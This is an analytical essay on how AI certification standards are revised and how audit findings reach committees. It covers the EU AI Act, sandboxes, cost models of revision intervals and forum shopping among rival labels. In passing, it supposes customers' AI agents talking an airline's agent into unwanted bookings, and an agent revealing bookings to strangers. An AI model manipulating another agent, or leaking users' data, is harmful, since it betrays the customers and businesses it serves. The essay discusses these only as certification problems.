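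The current requirements, set out in NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), took effect in late April. The biggest changes concern software updates and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. According to King's *Cyber Essentials Changes*, companies must now use multi-factor authentication for cloud services, and assessors mark several questions more strictly.

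Cyber Essentials can respond to a new threat much faster than an ISO standard can. If an attack becomes common just after a Cyber Essentials update, the next update can address it a year later, and most certificates under the old rules will lapse within another year. With an ISO standard, five years could pass before the review. If drafting then took two years and companies had three more to switch, the last of them would meet the new requirement ten years after the attack became common. ISO's committees can start a revision earlier, but the five-year rule doesn't require them to.

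The comparison is a little unfair to ISO. Cyber Essentials prescribes specific technical protections, which go out of date faster than management-system requirements like those in ISO/IEC 42001. ISO also needs agreement among national bodies with different interests, while the NCSC can act for one country. Five years may be acceptable for a general duty to assess risks, but it is far too long for a list of tests for AI agents. At the other extreme, AIUC-1 is revised every quarter.

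### A simple calculation of the best interval

A scheme owner can estimate a sensible interval by comparing the cost of revisions with the harm from delay. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose each revision costs K. Right after a revision, the standard causes no harm by being out of date. The yearly rate of harm then grows by c every year. With T years between revisions, the average yearly cost is:

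K/T + cT/2

The first term is the cost of a revision spread over T years, and the second is the average harm. Short intervals make the first term large, and long ones make the second large. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at:

T = √(2K/c)

If a revision costs $800,000 and c is $400,000, the best interval is two years. If c quadruples to $1.6 million because the technology changes faster, the best interval is one year.

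| Years between revisions | Average yearly cost, c = $400,000 | Average yearly cost, c = $1.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year | $1.7 million | $2.0 million |
| 1 | $1.0 million | $1.6 million |
| 2 | $0.8 million | $2.0 million |
| 5 | $1.16 million | $4.16 million |

Because of the square root, harm that grows four times as fast only halves the best interval. The speed of AI progress is therefore a reason to revise more often, but not in direct proportion. Nobody is likely to have a precise estimate of c, but the owner doesn't need one, because an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by only 25%. Large errors are still expensive. When c is $1.6 million, a five-year interval costs 2.6 times as much as the best one.

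The calculation leaves out several costs that would favour longer intervals. Certification bodies have to retrain auditors for each edition, and buyers find it harder to compare certificates when companies hold different versions. Companies also have to adapt to each revision. If each of the association's 40 companies spent $20,000 doing so, K would double to $1.6 million, and with c at $400,000 the best interval would rise from two years to 2.8.

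Small firms feel this most, because a supplier with five employees may have to read the same new requirements and run the same tests as a large one. Some would leave the scheme, and their customers would lose its protection. The formula also assumes that every revision removes all the accumulated harm, but a revision that only tidies the wording would not.

### Transition periods

When a new edition of a standard comes out, scheme owners allow a transition period during which certificates under the old edition remain valid. This gives certification bodies time to train auditors, accreditors time to check that the certification bodies are ready, and companies time to make any changes their products need.

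When a standard changes, one approach is to give every certificate holder the same deadline for moving to the new version. After the new edition of ISO/IEC 27001 came out in October 2022, certified companies had three years to move to it. Cyber Essentials instead lets certificates issued under the previous questions run for their full 12 months, and each renewal uses the questions current at the time, according to the security company Cyphere. IASME published the new questions ten weeks before they took effect.

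A company that expects to fail the new version has a reason to renew early under the old one. Cyphere notes that finishing under the old questions "buys time" for companies with weak security. The IT company BCN says the 2026 changes apply to assessment accounts opened from the changeover date, so which rules a company faces can depend on when it opens its account. A scheme owner could discourage early renewals by making the new certificate expire on the same date as the one it replaces.

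Long transitions can cancel much of the benefit of frequent revisions. In the calculation above, if every company waits D years before adopting a new edition, the average yearly harm rises by c × D. With c at $400,000 and a three-year wait, that adds $1.2 million a year, more than the $800,000 total cost of the best two-year cycle. Some companies will switch early and reduce the loss, but a scheme owner might still gain more from shortening the transition than from revising more often.

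Companies should get more time to meet some requirements than others. Changing how a company governs AI may take a year, but fixing an agent that reveals bookings to strangers should not take that long. The association could require urgent repairs within 60 days and give companies a year for everything else. It could also print the version of the standard on each certificate, so that a bank knows which test an agent passed.

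The association would also need a rule for companies that change their product during a transition. If every re-audit used the new version of the standard, the airline might postpone a useful safety update to stay under the old one. If re-audits could use the old version and also extend the certificate, a company that changed its agent often might never have to meet the new requirements. The association could allow re-audits under the old version but keep the certificate's original expiry date.

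## How findings reach standards bodies and regulators

A standards committee can review its work every year and still miss a fault that auditors already know about. Suppose an auditor examines a program that sorts job applications. The standard requires the program to recommend similar shares of the men and women it scores, and it does. But it first discards every application with a gap of more than a year in the work history, and most of those come from mothers, so women are still at a disadvantage. The standard should have required similar shares of all the men and women who apply, including those discarded before scoring.

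### Four steps from a finding to a revision

For that finding to change the standard, four things have to happen:

1. The auditor records it as a problem with the standard.
2. Somebody pools it with findings from other audits.
3. The pooled findings reach a body that can change the standard.
4. That body has to answer, even if it decides to change nothing.

The first step can fail because the form has no space for the finding. The company has broken no requirement, so the auditor has no nonconformity to record. The auditor could list the filter as an opportunity for improvement, but that note goes to the company, not the committee.

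Unless auditors pool their findings, a filter like this looks like one company's quirk. If five of the 30 programs on the market use such a filter and each auditor examines three programs, an auditor has only about a 6% chance of seeing it more than once.

Confidentiality makes it harder to pool findings, because certification bodies generally may not pass on what they learn about a client without the client's consent. Removing the client's name helps less in a field with few companies, where a description of the product may be enough to identify its maker.

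Liability discourages people from writing the finding down. A note that a certified program shuts out mothers would help people sue the company, and perhaps the auditor. For products that injure people or damage property, the legal risk will grow from 9 December 2026, when the EU's revised product-liability rules will cover software and let courts order companies to disclose evidence.

Companies and certification bodies also have commercial reasons not to report gaps in a standard. The audited company doesn't want rivals to learn how its program works. A certification body that reports a gap tells its customers that the certificates it sells overlook something important. An auditor who hesitates to report a client's faults has even less reason to report a fault in the standard itself.

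The last step needs a rule of its own, because a scheduled review does not oblige the committee to answer any particular finding.

### What companies and authorities must report under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act tries to build these steps into law. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, and relies on standards to spell out the details. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed many of these duties, partly because the standards were late. The duties for listed uses such as hiring will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

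The Act creates several reporting duties, each with a different recipient. Market surveillance authorities are the national regulators that police products on sale, and notifying authorities designate the notified bodies.

| Who reports | What they report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A provider, after a serious incident | Death, serious harm, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days | The market surveillance authority where it happened, which informs the European Commission |
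| A provider, from monitoring after sale | Data on how the system performs throughout its life | Nobody, unless an authority asks |
| A notified body | Certificates it grants, refuses, suspends or withdraws | The notifying authority and, for some decisions, other notified bodies |
| A national authority that runs a sandbox | An exit report on each project, and a yearly report with lessons and recommendations | The participant gets the exit report; the Commission's AI Office and the AI Board of member states get the yearly report |

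Sandboxes are trials in which a company develops or tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision. The Commission and the Board may see the exit report from a sandbox only if the company agrees.

All of these could miss the hiring program's filter. No notified body would examine the program, because the Act lets providers of hiring tools assess their own tools. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) predicts that most of what a company learns from such a self-assessment will stay inside the company. The filter might count as a serious incident if it amounts to unlawful discrimination, but the provider makes that judgement first and has incentives to decide that it doesn't. Monitoring data might reveal the problem, but they stay with the provider until an authority knows to ask for them.

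Notified bodies will mostly see AI inside products such as medical devices. Under the July amendments, bodies already designated under certain product laws may assess the AI in those products without separate designation under the AI Act, subject to some conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This should ease a shortage of assessors, but some of the first people to gather evidence about the AI requirements will be product specialists who may have little experience of AI.

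A test at a Luxembourg bank illustrates how much can fall below the reporting threshold. In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) checked the bank's customer-service chatbot for bias. Staff wrote more than 100 test questions in English, French and German, covering 11 characteristics such as country of origin. The researchers found no overt discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filter sometimes refused a request about one community as inappropriate and accepted a very similar request about another.

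The bank decided to adjust the filter, which formally closed the matter because the finding did not require an incident report. Buscemi and colleagues expect the same fault wherever safety filters react to such characteristics, but every other bank has to discover it independently because nobody is required to report it to a standards committee.

### The missing route to standards committees

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which drafts the AI standards for the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, needs to know when a standard is failing, but none of the reports in the table has to be sent to the committee. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that evidence of failing standards therefore accumulates in companies' risk files and sandbox reports, with no structured process for bringing it into the next revision.

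Nannini and colleagues do not expect any of the planned standards to make companies report a standard's faults to JTC 21, because nothing in the Act requires it. Neither of the two mechanisms they considered fills this gap. The draft quality-management standard let companies set up a process for people to raise concerns about an AI system, but that process was internal to the company. The Commission checks whether a standard fits the law before accepting it, but not whether it has worked in practice.

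They propose three remedies:

- Sandbox participants would fill in a common form that asks whether the standards they used were adequate, as well as whether their systems complied.
- National sandbox authorities would have formal contacts with JTC 21 and its international counterparts, so that findings could inform revisions already under way.
- Researchers would compare sandboxes across countries to find out where different readings of a requirement point to a gap in the standard.

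The form would help record findings, the comparisons would help pool them, and the contacts would help find someone to receive them. None of the three would oblige JTC 21 to answer. All three also depend on sandboxes, so they would miss findings from companies that never enter one. A simple addition would be a public log of the findings JTC 21 receives and its reply to each.

Some findings can still get through. Notified bodies must either take part in standards work or keep up with it, so an assessor who sits on a committee can describe a problem there, as far as confidentiality allows. When a national authority finds that a high-risk system breaks the rules, it must say whether shortcomings in a standard are to blame. A dispute over such a case can lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the standard's legal status. Another procedure, which fits the hiring program well, covers systems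 that comply with the Act but still pose a risk. But these procedures start only when an authority has opened a case against one product, and if a bad requirement is withdrawn, someone still has to write a better one.

### A map of the whole cycle

Buscemi and colleagues describe five stages that lead from a legal duty to a revised rule: map, assess, report, learn and adapt. The initials give their model its name. In the hiring example, the company maps its duty to prevent discrimination onto a test of recommendation rates, assesses the program and reports the results in a form that others can compare. Regulators and standards writers then learn from many companies' reports, and someone adapts the test, guidance, standard or law.

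Each of the first three stages can produce a lesson that a pass or fail result does not record. For example, while mapping the duty, the company's lawyers and engineers might discover that they disagree about when somebody becomes an applicant. Buscemi and colleagues want companies to write down such lessons separately, and suggest including them in the documents prepared for conformity assessment.

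A company can change its tests within days or weeks, while national guidance may take months and standards take years. The product that prompted a revision may have changed substantially by the time the revision arrives.

The model can help identify where findings stop being passed on. The Luxembourg bank, for example, mapped, assessed and reported internally, but the finding did not reach anyone outside the bank who could learn from it. The model does not prescribe a test, report format or duty, and Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that their cases do not show that using it improved any outcome.

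### What regulators learn from sandboxes

Sandboxes are the Act's main tool for gathering this kind of evidence, and they have a poor record in finance, where regulators first used them widely. Buscemi and colleagues cite Allen's 2025 review of ten years of financial sandboxes, which found limited evidence that benefits to participating firms led to improvements in the wider regulatory system. They also cite earlier research suggesting that regulators might get many of the same benefits from innovation hubs, which give companies access to specialist advice.

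A company enters a regulatory sandbox to get its product to market, and the regulator can point to the launch as a success even if it has learned nothing about its own rules. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that a sandbox should set its questions in advance, keep results from failed trials, report results in comparable forms and have a definite route for findings to influence the rules.

Covenance, an Italian start-up whose software helps companies assess data-protection risks, took part in an EU-coordinated sandbox pilot in which legal experts played the role of the national authority. The start-up had to pay for all the computing its tests required, which limited their scale. If that is typical, evidence from sandboxes will over-represent companies that can afford large tests. The pilot's organisers would pass this finding on to the AI Office, but the only known result so far is that Covenance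 changed its product.

The timetable is another problem. The July amendments gave member states until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running. A country that opens one on that date will have four months of experience when the duties for hiring tools begin. Its first yearly report will be due in August 2028, when the last of the high-risk duties start to apply. The first European standards will therefore contain few lessons from these sandboxes, so the arrangements for the second editions matter more.

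### The case against early precision

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the five-stage model, warn against settling the details too soon. They use a sociological model called Coleman's bathtub, in which pressure flows down from lawmakers to companies and evidence flows back up through regulators and other intermediaries. The evidence comes from people working out what a vague duty means for a real product. If a standard fixes that meaning first, companies test against it and stop examining what the duty requires.

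The hiring standard shows the danger of early precision, because defining fairness as similar recommendation rates among scored applications closed the question of which applications the program should score. Early precision can also favour powerful companies with the most staff on the committee, which may define a requirement as whatever they find easy to meet. And a very specific standard covers new kinds of AI badly, so committees have to write additional standards, which may not fit together.

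A serious weakness of the argument is that people have less protection while everyone is learning. The lack of precise standards was one reason EU lawmakers postponed the duties for hiring tools by 16 months. Vague duties are also harder on small companies, which can't afford long discussions with lawyers. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues accept that certainty should remain the goal, and say their argument does not excuse deliberately vague rules.

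*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes that general standards describe types of tests and the evidence a company must keep, while separate documents for medicine, banking and other sectors set the pass marks. A miss rate that is acceptable for moderating online posts could be dangerous in medical diagnosis.

This is sensible, but a standard can also fix its measures too early, not just its pass marks. The hiring standard used the wrong measure, although its threshold was fine. A standard can reduce that risk by requiring companies to keep raw counts at every stage, from application to job offer. A committee could then use old records to calculate a better measure, even one nobody had thought of when the standard was published.

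### How a new edition gains legal force

Revising a standard changes what the law requires only if the law refers to the new edition. Some laws name a dated edition. US federal agencies must do this when they make a private standard part of a regulation, and later editions don't count until the agency changes its rule. This makes it clear which text applies, but agencies often fail to update the reference. The federal workplace-safety rules still cite some standards from the 1950s and 1960s.

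Other laws automatically follow the latest edition of a standard. Nevada requires businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the current version of the card industry's data security standard. Improvements take effect without legislators having to act, but an unelected council founded by card companies can change the legal duties of Nevada businesses.

In the EU, the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard that supports particular legal requirements. Committees of national delegates draft it, and an annex matches each part to the requirement it supports. Consultants appointed by the Commission check this annex, and national standards bodies normally comment and vote in two rounds. According to the Commission's reply to a complaint, published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission then reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official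 Journal.

Citation creates a "presumption of conformity". Authorities treat a company that follows the cited standard as complying with the law unless they can prove otherwise, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Act limits this presumption to the requirements that the standard covers, according to the text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that its approach meets the requirements.

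The presumption belongs to the edition that the Commission cited. If JTC 21 corrected the hiring standard, companies that adopted the new edition would not gain the presumption from it until the Commission changed the citation, while companies that kept the faulty edition would still have it. This extra step can delay a correction, although the Commission updates citations regularly. In January, for example, it amended a 2021 decision on sterilising health-care products, as DIN Media's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/197* (2026) records.

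So far the Commission has cited one harmonised AI standard, EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management at providers of AI systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the other requested standards were still under development. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

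CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard to Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. A company that follows the standard is therefore presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, but not its requirements that a hiring program be accurate and under adequate human control. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, by October. It recommends a code of practice instead, but following the code does not create a presumption of compliance.

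### Speed and democratic control

Faster standards could mean less public control over rules that have nearly the force of law. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and large companies can pay staff to attend their meetings for years. To make up for delays, the two organisations decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful first vote. Skipping the usual second vote takes away a chance for critics to find out whether the committee dealt with their objections.

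A non-governmental organisation complained in 2025 that the European Commission was doing too little to make work on AI standards transparent and inclusive. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work, but suggested that the Commission push them to be more open.

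EU governments and the European Parliament can also formally object to a harmonised standard. Having to buy a standard before reading it makes it hard for the people it affects to object. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to give two non-profit organisations access to four standards, mostly on toy safety, because harmonised standards are part of EU law.

Legislation can move faster than standard-setting. The Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and they became law less than eight months later, whereas the first AI standard took more than three years from request to citation. Among other things, the amendments banned AI systems for making intimate images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. Legislators can evidently act quickly when a harm is visible and politically urgent. A flaw in how a hiring standard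 counts applicants is neither visible nor politically urgent, so correcting it requires a routine procedure.

One safe way to gain speed is to make removing a requirement quicker than adding one. The Commission could suspend the presumption of conformity for a single faulty clause within weeks, while the committee took a year or more to write its replacement. Companies would have to show compliance on that point in some other way, which would cost them money, but no private body would have created a new legal duty in haste. New requirements would still go through the full process of comments and votes.

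### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has had a working system for reports of this kind since the 1970s. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood when it could descend and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

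The FAA started a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the collection. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports. Experienced pilots and controllers read them, call the reporters if something is unclear, and remove names and other identifying details. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days generally escape a fine or suspension, unless the case involves an accident or a crime.

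The system handles the first three steps well. Pilots have a form for near misses in which nobody broke a rule, NASA pools the reports in a public database, and it sends alerts to whoever can fix the problem, though it can't make them act. A separate law requires the Department of Transportation to respond in writing within 90 days to each recommendation from the NTSB, the accident investigator, and to give reasons if it rejects one.

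It is hard to measure how much this has improved safety. Reports are voluntary, so their number doesn't show how often something happens. Aircraft and training have also improved since 1976. The best evidence that the system helps is that pilots keep using it and that reports have led to specific fixes, such as clearer charts and runway markings.

Regulators can make a bad decision even when they have good information. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution, and a second crash killed 157 people.

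A neutral body could collect auditors' reports about AI standards in the same way. EU aviation law goes further than the American system. It requires airline staff and others to report certain events within 72 hours, protects them from punishment for most honest mistakes, and gathers the reports in a central European database. But pilots have a motive to report that auditors lack, because their own safety may be at risk. Confidentiality alone would probably bring in fewer reports from auditors than from pilots, so an accreditor might have to require certification bodies to submit them.

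### Testing and certification before the Grenfell fire

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread through cladding panels made of thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) found that the government already had evidence 16 years before the fire that such panels were dangerous.

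Official guidance accepted external surfaces rated "Class 0" on the basis of small-scale laboratory tests. A parliamentary committee had questioned such tests in 1999 and wanted tests on whole cladding systems. In 2001, a large-scale test for the government showed that panels with a plain polyethylene core burned violently. The government kept the results confidential and left Class 0 in its guidance. The department that could change the rule had the results, but nobody outside knew enough to demand an answer. The inquiry also found that a later drive to cut regulation led officials to ignore or delay matters of safety.

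Manufacturers hid evidence too. Arconic, which made the panels, concealed from the market its test results showing that the panels were especially dangerous when bent into the box-like shape later used on the tower. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a large-scale test with the help of fire-resistant boards that the test report did not mention.

Neither the certifier nor its accreditor uncovered this. The British Board of Agrément certified the panels, and the inquiry found that it failed to manage the conflict between attracting customers and examining their products rigorously. UKAS, its accreditor, relied too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed. A better reporting route would have achieved little, because several of the people who held the evidence did not want to pass it on.

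Two of the inquiry's recommendations address that. Manufacturers would have to give a new construction regulator a product's full test history, including failures, and certificates would include the test results behind them. The government would also have to keep a public record of recommendations from inquiries, coroners and parliamentary committees, and explain what it did about each or why it refused.

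In 2025 the government accepted most of the recommendations in full, but it refused to let the new regulator test and certify products itself, arguing that this would create another conflict of interest. The concern is reasonable, since a regulator that had issued a certificate would have a reason to ignore evidence against it.

For AI, the test history may be more useful, because it would show a committee how many versions of a hiring program failed before one passed.

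### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires independent audits but gives the city no way to learn from them. Employers that rely heavily on an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote need a bias audit from the past year and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides the selection rate of each sex and ethnic group by the rate of the group with the highest one. If a tool selects 20% of men and 16% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

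The law sets no minimum ratio, and employers don't have to send their audits to the city. They also decide for themselves whether their tool is important enough to the decision to fall under the law. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues searched for published audits at 391 employers and found only 18. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, used no such tool, or decided that the law didn't apply to theirs.

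The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. An audit published by the New York State comptroller in December 2025 found that the department had received two complaints in the law's first two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that a tool was involved. Complaining was also difficult, as three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

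Because of these failures, the city doesn't know how many employers ignore the law, whether its definition leaves out the most harmful tools, or whether the ratio measures the right thing. Better enforcement would answer only the first question. To answer the other two, the city would need every employer that uses hiring software, including those that consider themselves exempt, to file a short standard form. The form would name the tool, describe its role, give the number of applicants at each stage and include any audit. The department could then compare tools across employers and report every year to the city council, which can change the law. Employers would object to the paperwork, but most of the figures are already in their hiring software.

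## Creating new certification schemes

Some findings reach the right committee but produce no change because the problem lies outside the committee's scheme. For example, the association's scenarios for customer-service agents all involve human callers. If customers' own AI agents keep talking the airline's agent into bookings that nobody wanted, the association can add a few scenarios, but the problem may need a different kind of test. Somebody then has to decide whether to extend the existing scheme or create a new one.

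### When revision is not enough

A new kind of product may have so little in common with the old one that few existing requirements apply to it. AIUC could extend AIUC-1 to interactions between agents because an agent that interacts with others still has to protect data and resist attacks. But if the association had to replace 900 of its 1,000 scenarios, extending the scheme would save little work. Both certificates would also have the same name, so buyers would have to find out which of two very different tests a product had passed.

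A familiar product can pose a risk that its existing certification scheme was not designed to cover. The Marine Stewardship Council designed its fishing standard to protect fish stocks and the marine environment, and chose its experts accordingly. In 2014, Fair Trade USA, which certifies goods such as coffee, launched a separate fisheries standard that covers crews' pay and safety. The Council later added some rules on forced labour, but a buyer who cares mainly about crews still has a reason to prefer Fair Trade USA's standard.

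The third reason to create a new scheme is that the owner of an existing one refuses to change it. Fair Trade USA once belonged to the international Fairtrade system, which accepted coffee only from cooperatives of small farmers. It left at the end of 2011 to certify large plantations as well, because their workers can be even poorer than small farmers. Some of the coffee companies that had built the movement accused it of lowering standards to supply big buyers. Its reason and their accusation may both be accurate, and an owner is sometimes right to refuse a change. A good way to judge a breakaway scheme is to ask why some products that pass it would fail the old one.

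New schemes also make labels harder for shoppers to understand. Ecolabel Index, a directory of environmental labels, lists more than 450, and few shoppers could explain what ten of them mean. An organization should therefore have a stronger reason to create a scheme than wanting its own label.

### How a new scheme earns trust

Creating a certification scheme starts with drafting a standard, and much depends on who drafts it. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter to bodies that write standards for corporate behaviour, recommends that they disclose their funding and any conditions attached to it. It also recommends that industry have no part in choosing the committee members who represent other groups, and that standards bodies explain why they reject comments. A new scheme can adopt such rules more easily than an old one because it has no existing committee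 members who could lose their seats.

Drafters of AI schemes also need tests that work, because a fair process can't make up for bad ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain very hard to build, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

Pilot audits are the cheapest way to find out whether certification bodies reach the same verdicts. Suppose two bodies test the same 20 agents without seeing each other's results. Each passes 18, and they agree about 18 of the 20. If each had handed out its 18 passes at random, they would still have agreed about 16 agents on average. Their agreement on failures is more informative. Three agents failed at least one audit, and only one of those failed both. A pilot should therefore include plenty of bad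 products, some with faults that the organisers planted.

Next, an accreditation body evaluates the scheme and the certification bodies that want to use it. Accreditors normally watch an auditor at work before accrediting a certification body, so someone has to apply for a certificate before the body can issue certificates with the accreditor's mark. Companies obtained certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024, but ISO did not publish ISO/IEC 42006, its dedicated rules for certification bodies, until July 2025. Early certificates from any new scheme therefore deserve some extra caution.

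Even an accredited scheme is of little use until buyers or lawmakers recognise it, and companies won't pay for a certificate that nobody asks for. A founder who wrote 1,000 scenarios for dealings between agents, at $500 each, would spend $500,000 before issuing a certificate. If ten companies each paid $10,000 a year, the founder would need five years to earn that back, even with no running costs.

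A large buyer can create early demand for a new certification scheme. Unilever, then one of the world's biggest buyers of frozen fish, founded the Marine Stewardship Council with the conservation group WWF in 1997. Unilever had promised to buy all its fish from sustainable sources by 2005. It missed that target, but the promise gave fisheries a reason to seek the label before shoppers had heard of it. Insurers, charities and governments can also pay the start-up costs, though each will want the scheme to cover the harms it cares about.

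### Why companies may choose the easiest scheme

Once a field has several schemes, companies can choose the one they are most likely to pass. Economists call this forum shopping, after the practice of suing in whichever court seems most favorable.

Suppose a company can afford to apply for only one label. It has a 40% chance of earning a strict label worth 10 units of money to it, and a 90% chance of earning a lenient label worth 5.

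| Label | Value if the company passes | Chance of passing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Lenient, before buyers notice | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Lenient, after buyers notice | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

The company picks the lenient label. If buyers notice how easy it is to earn and value it at 4, the company switches to the strict one. Any value below about 4.4 leads to the switch, so a modest loss of reputation is enough to cause it.

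A company with a better product might have a 0.8 chance of passing the strict test. It would expect 8 from the strict label and at most 5 from the lenient one. The lenient scheme therefore attracts the weaker products, which gives buyers another reason to value it less. But if buyers can't tell the labels apart and value both at 7, the better company expects 5.6 from the strict test and at least 6.3 from the lenient one, so even companies with good products leave the strict scheme.

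The example also assumes that a company applies only once. Suppose it can try the strict test first and fall back on the lenient one, and that any product that passes the strict test would also pass the lenient one. The product has a 0.5 chance of failing the first and passing the second, so the expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5, less the cost of the extra audits. A strict scheme can make this less attractive by publishing its refusals, although companies that fear a public refusal may then stay away.

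Lerner and Tirole (2006) analysed this kind of choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping*. Their main example is a company that wants a standards body to endorse its technology, but the model also fits authors choosing a journal and borrowers choosing a rating agency. In a simplified version, users value a product at a + b + c:

- a is what they already know in its favour or against it;
- b is a quality that only the certifier can discover;
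- c is any concession from the owner, such as a lower price.

Each certifier endorses products whose b is at least some threshold t, and certifiers that care more about the owner's interests set a lower t. Users accept an endorsed product if its average value to them is not negative:

a + c + E(b | b ≥ t) ≥ 0

The middle term of this formula is the average quality of everything the certifier endorses. The owner looks for the lowest threshold that still satisfies users. Suppose b is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, so its average among endorsed products is (t + 10)/2. If a is −2 and the owner concedes nothing, a threshold of −6 satisfies users, and the product has an 80% chance of endorsement. If a is −6, users require a threshold of 2, and the chance drops to 40%. A concession worth 2 would raise it to 60%.

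In this model, products that users already like go to lenient certifiers, and doubtful ones need strict certifiers or larger concessions. In the label example, the company with the better product chose the strict test because it knew something about the product's quality that buyers didn't, and the strict label let it show them. The model's *a*, by contrast, describes what users already know.

The model also shows that forum shopping can hurt users even when they know how strict each certifier is. The owner picks a certifier so lenient that users only break even on average, although a stricter one would leave them better off. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2007) later examined close to 60 standards bodies and found, as the model predicts, that those friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them. This supports the model for technical standards, but the study did not cover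 safety certificates.

Evidence from privacy seals on websites suggests that buyers can fail to notice leniency for years. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Edelman compared certificates with the results of an independent service that checked websites for spam and harmful downloads. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Sites certified by BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter rules, did better. The US Federal Trade Commission later charged that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled the case. Few visitors investigate a seal, so the correction in the last row of the table may never happen.

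### Rival forest labels

Forestry has the longest record of open competition between a strict scheme and more lenient ones. Environmental groups, timber traders and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, a year after governments failed to agree on a forest treaty. The American timber industry's trade association responded with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), in which companies at first reported on themselves. European forest owners founded a third scheme, now called PEFC, in 1999. PEFC endorses national schemes, including SFI, and covers far more forest than the FSC.

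In *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes*, Overdevest (2010) found that competition pushed the industry's schemes to raise their standards, rather than pushing the FSC to relax its rules to win companies back. Environmental groups and others published side-by-side comparisons that exposed gaps in the industry's schemes, and those schemes closed some of the gaps, for instance by strengthening independent auditing.

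The British government applied similar pressure as a buyer. In 2004, its timber advisers judged that FSC certificates were good evidence of sustainable wood, while PEFC and SFI certificates showed only that wood was legal. This made the two more lenient labels less valuable, and the government said exactly how to restore their value. Both schemes changed their rules and qualified as sustainable the following year.

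Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore (2020) give a less optimistic account in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* They distinguish how many issues a scheme covers from how specific and demanding its rules are. In the United States, the FSC and SFI both added requirements, but the FSC stayed more demanding on ecological issues that cost companies money, while SFI tended to add requirements on issues that cost them less.

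The two studies are compatible. When a comparison counts topics, a scheme can score higher by adding a page on staff training. That page may well be useful, but it doesn't protect streams from logging. Comparisons raise standards most when they cover the expensive requirements. Both studies looked mainly at written rules, and stricter rules do not always mean healthier forests.

Expecting the same from AI would be risky. Campaigners spent years studying forest standards, and a few famous retailers bought enough wood to make threats credible. Home Depot promised to favour certified wood in 1999 after such a campaign. A small shop that rents an AI customer-service agent has nobody to read two AI standards for it.

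### Official schemes that came slowly

Governments can give a new scheme recognition from the start, but that has not guaranteed speed or customers.

| Scheme | Legal or official start | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection certification | The law took effect in May 2018 | The first national scheme in May 2022 and the first EU-wide seal in October 2022 |
| EU cybersecurity certification | The law took effect in June 2019 | The first scheme in January 2024, open for use from February 2025 |
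| Malta's AI certification | Launched in summer 2020 | No applicants by May 2021 |

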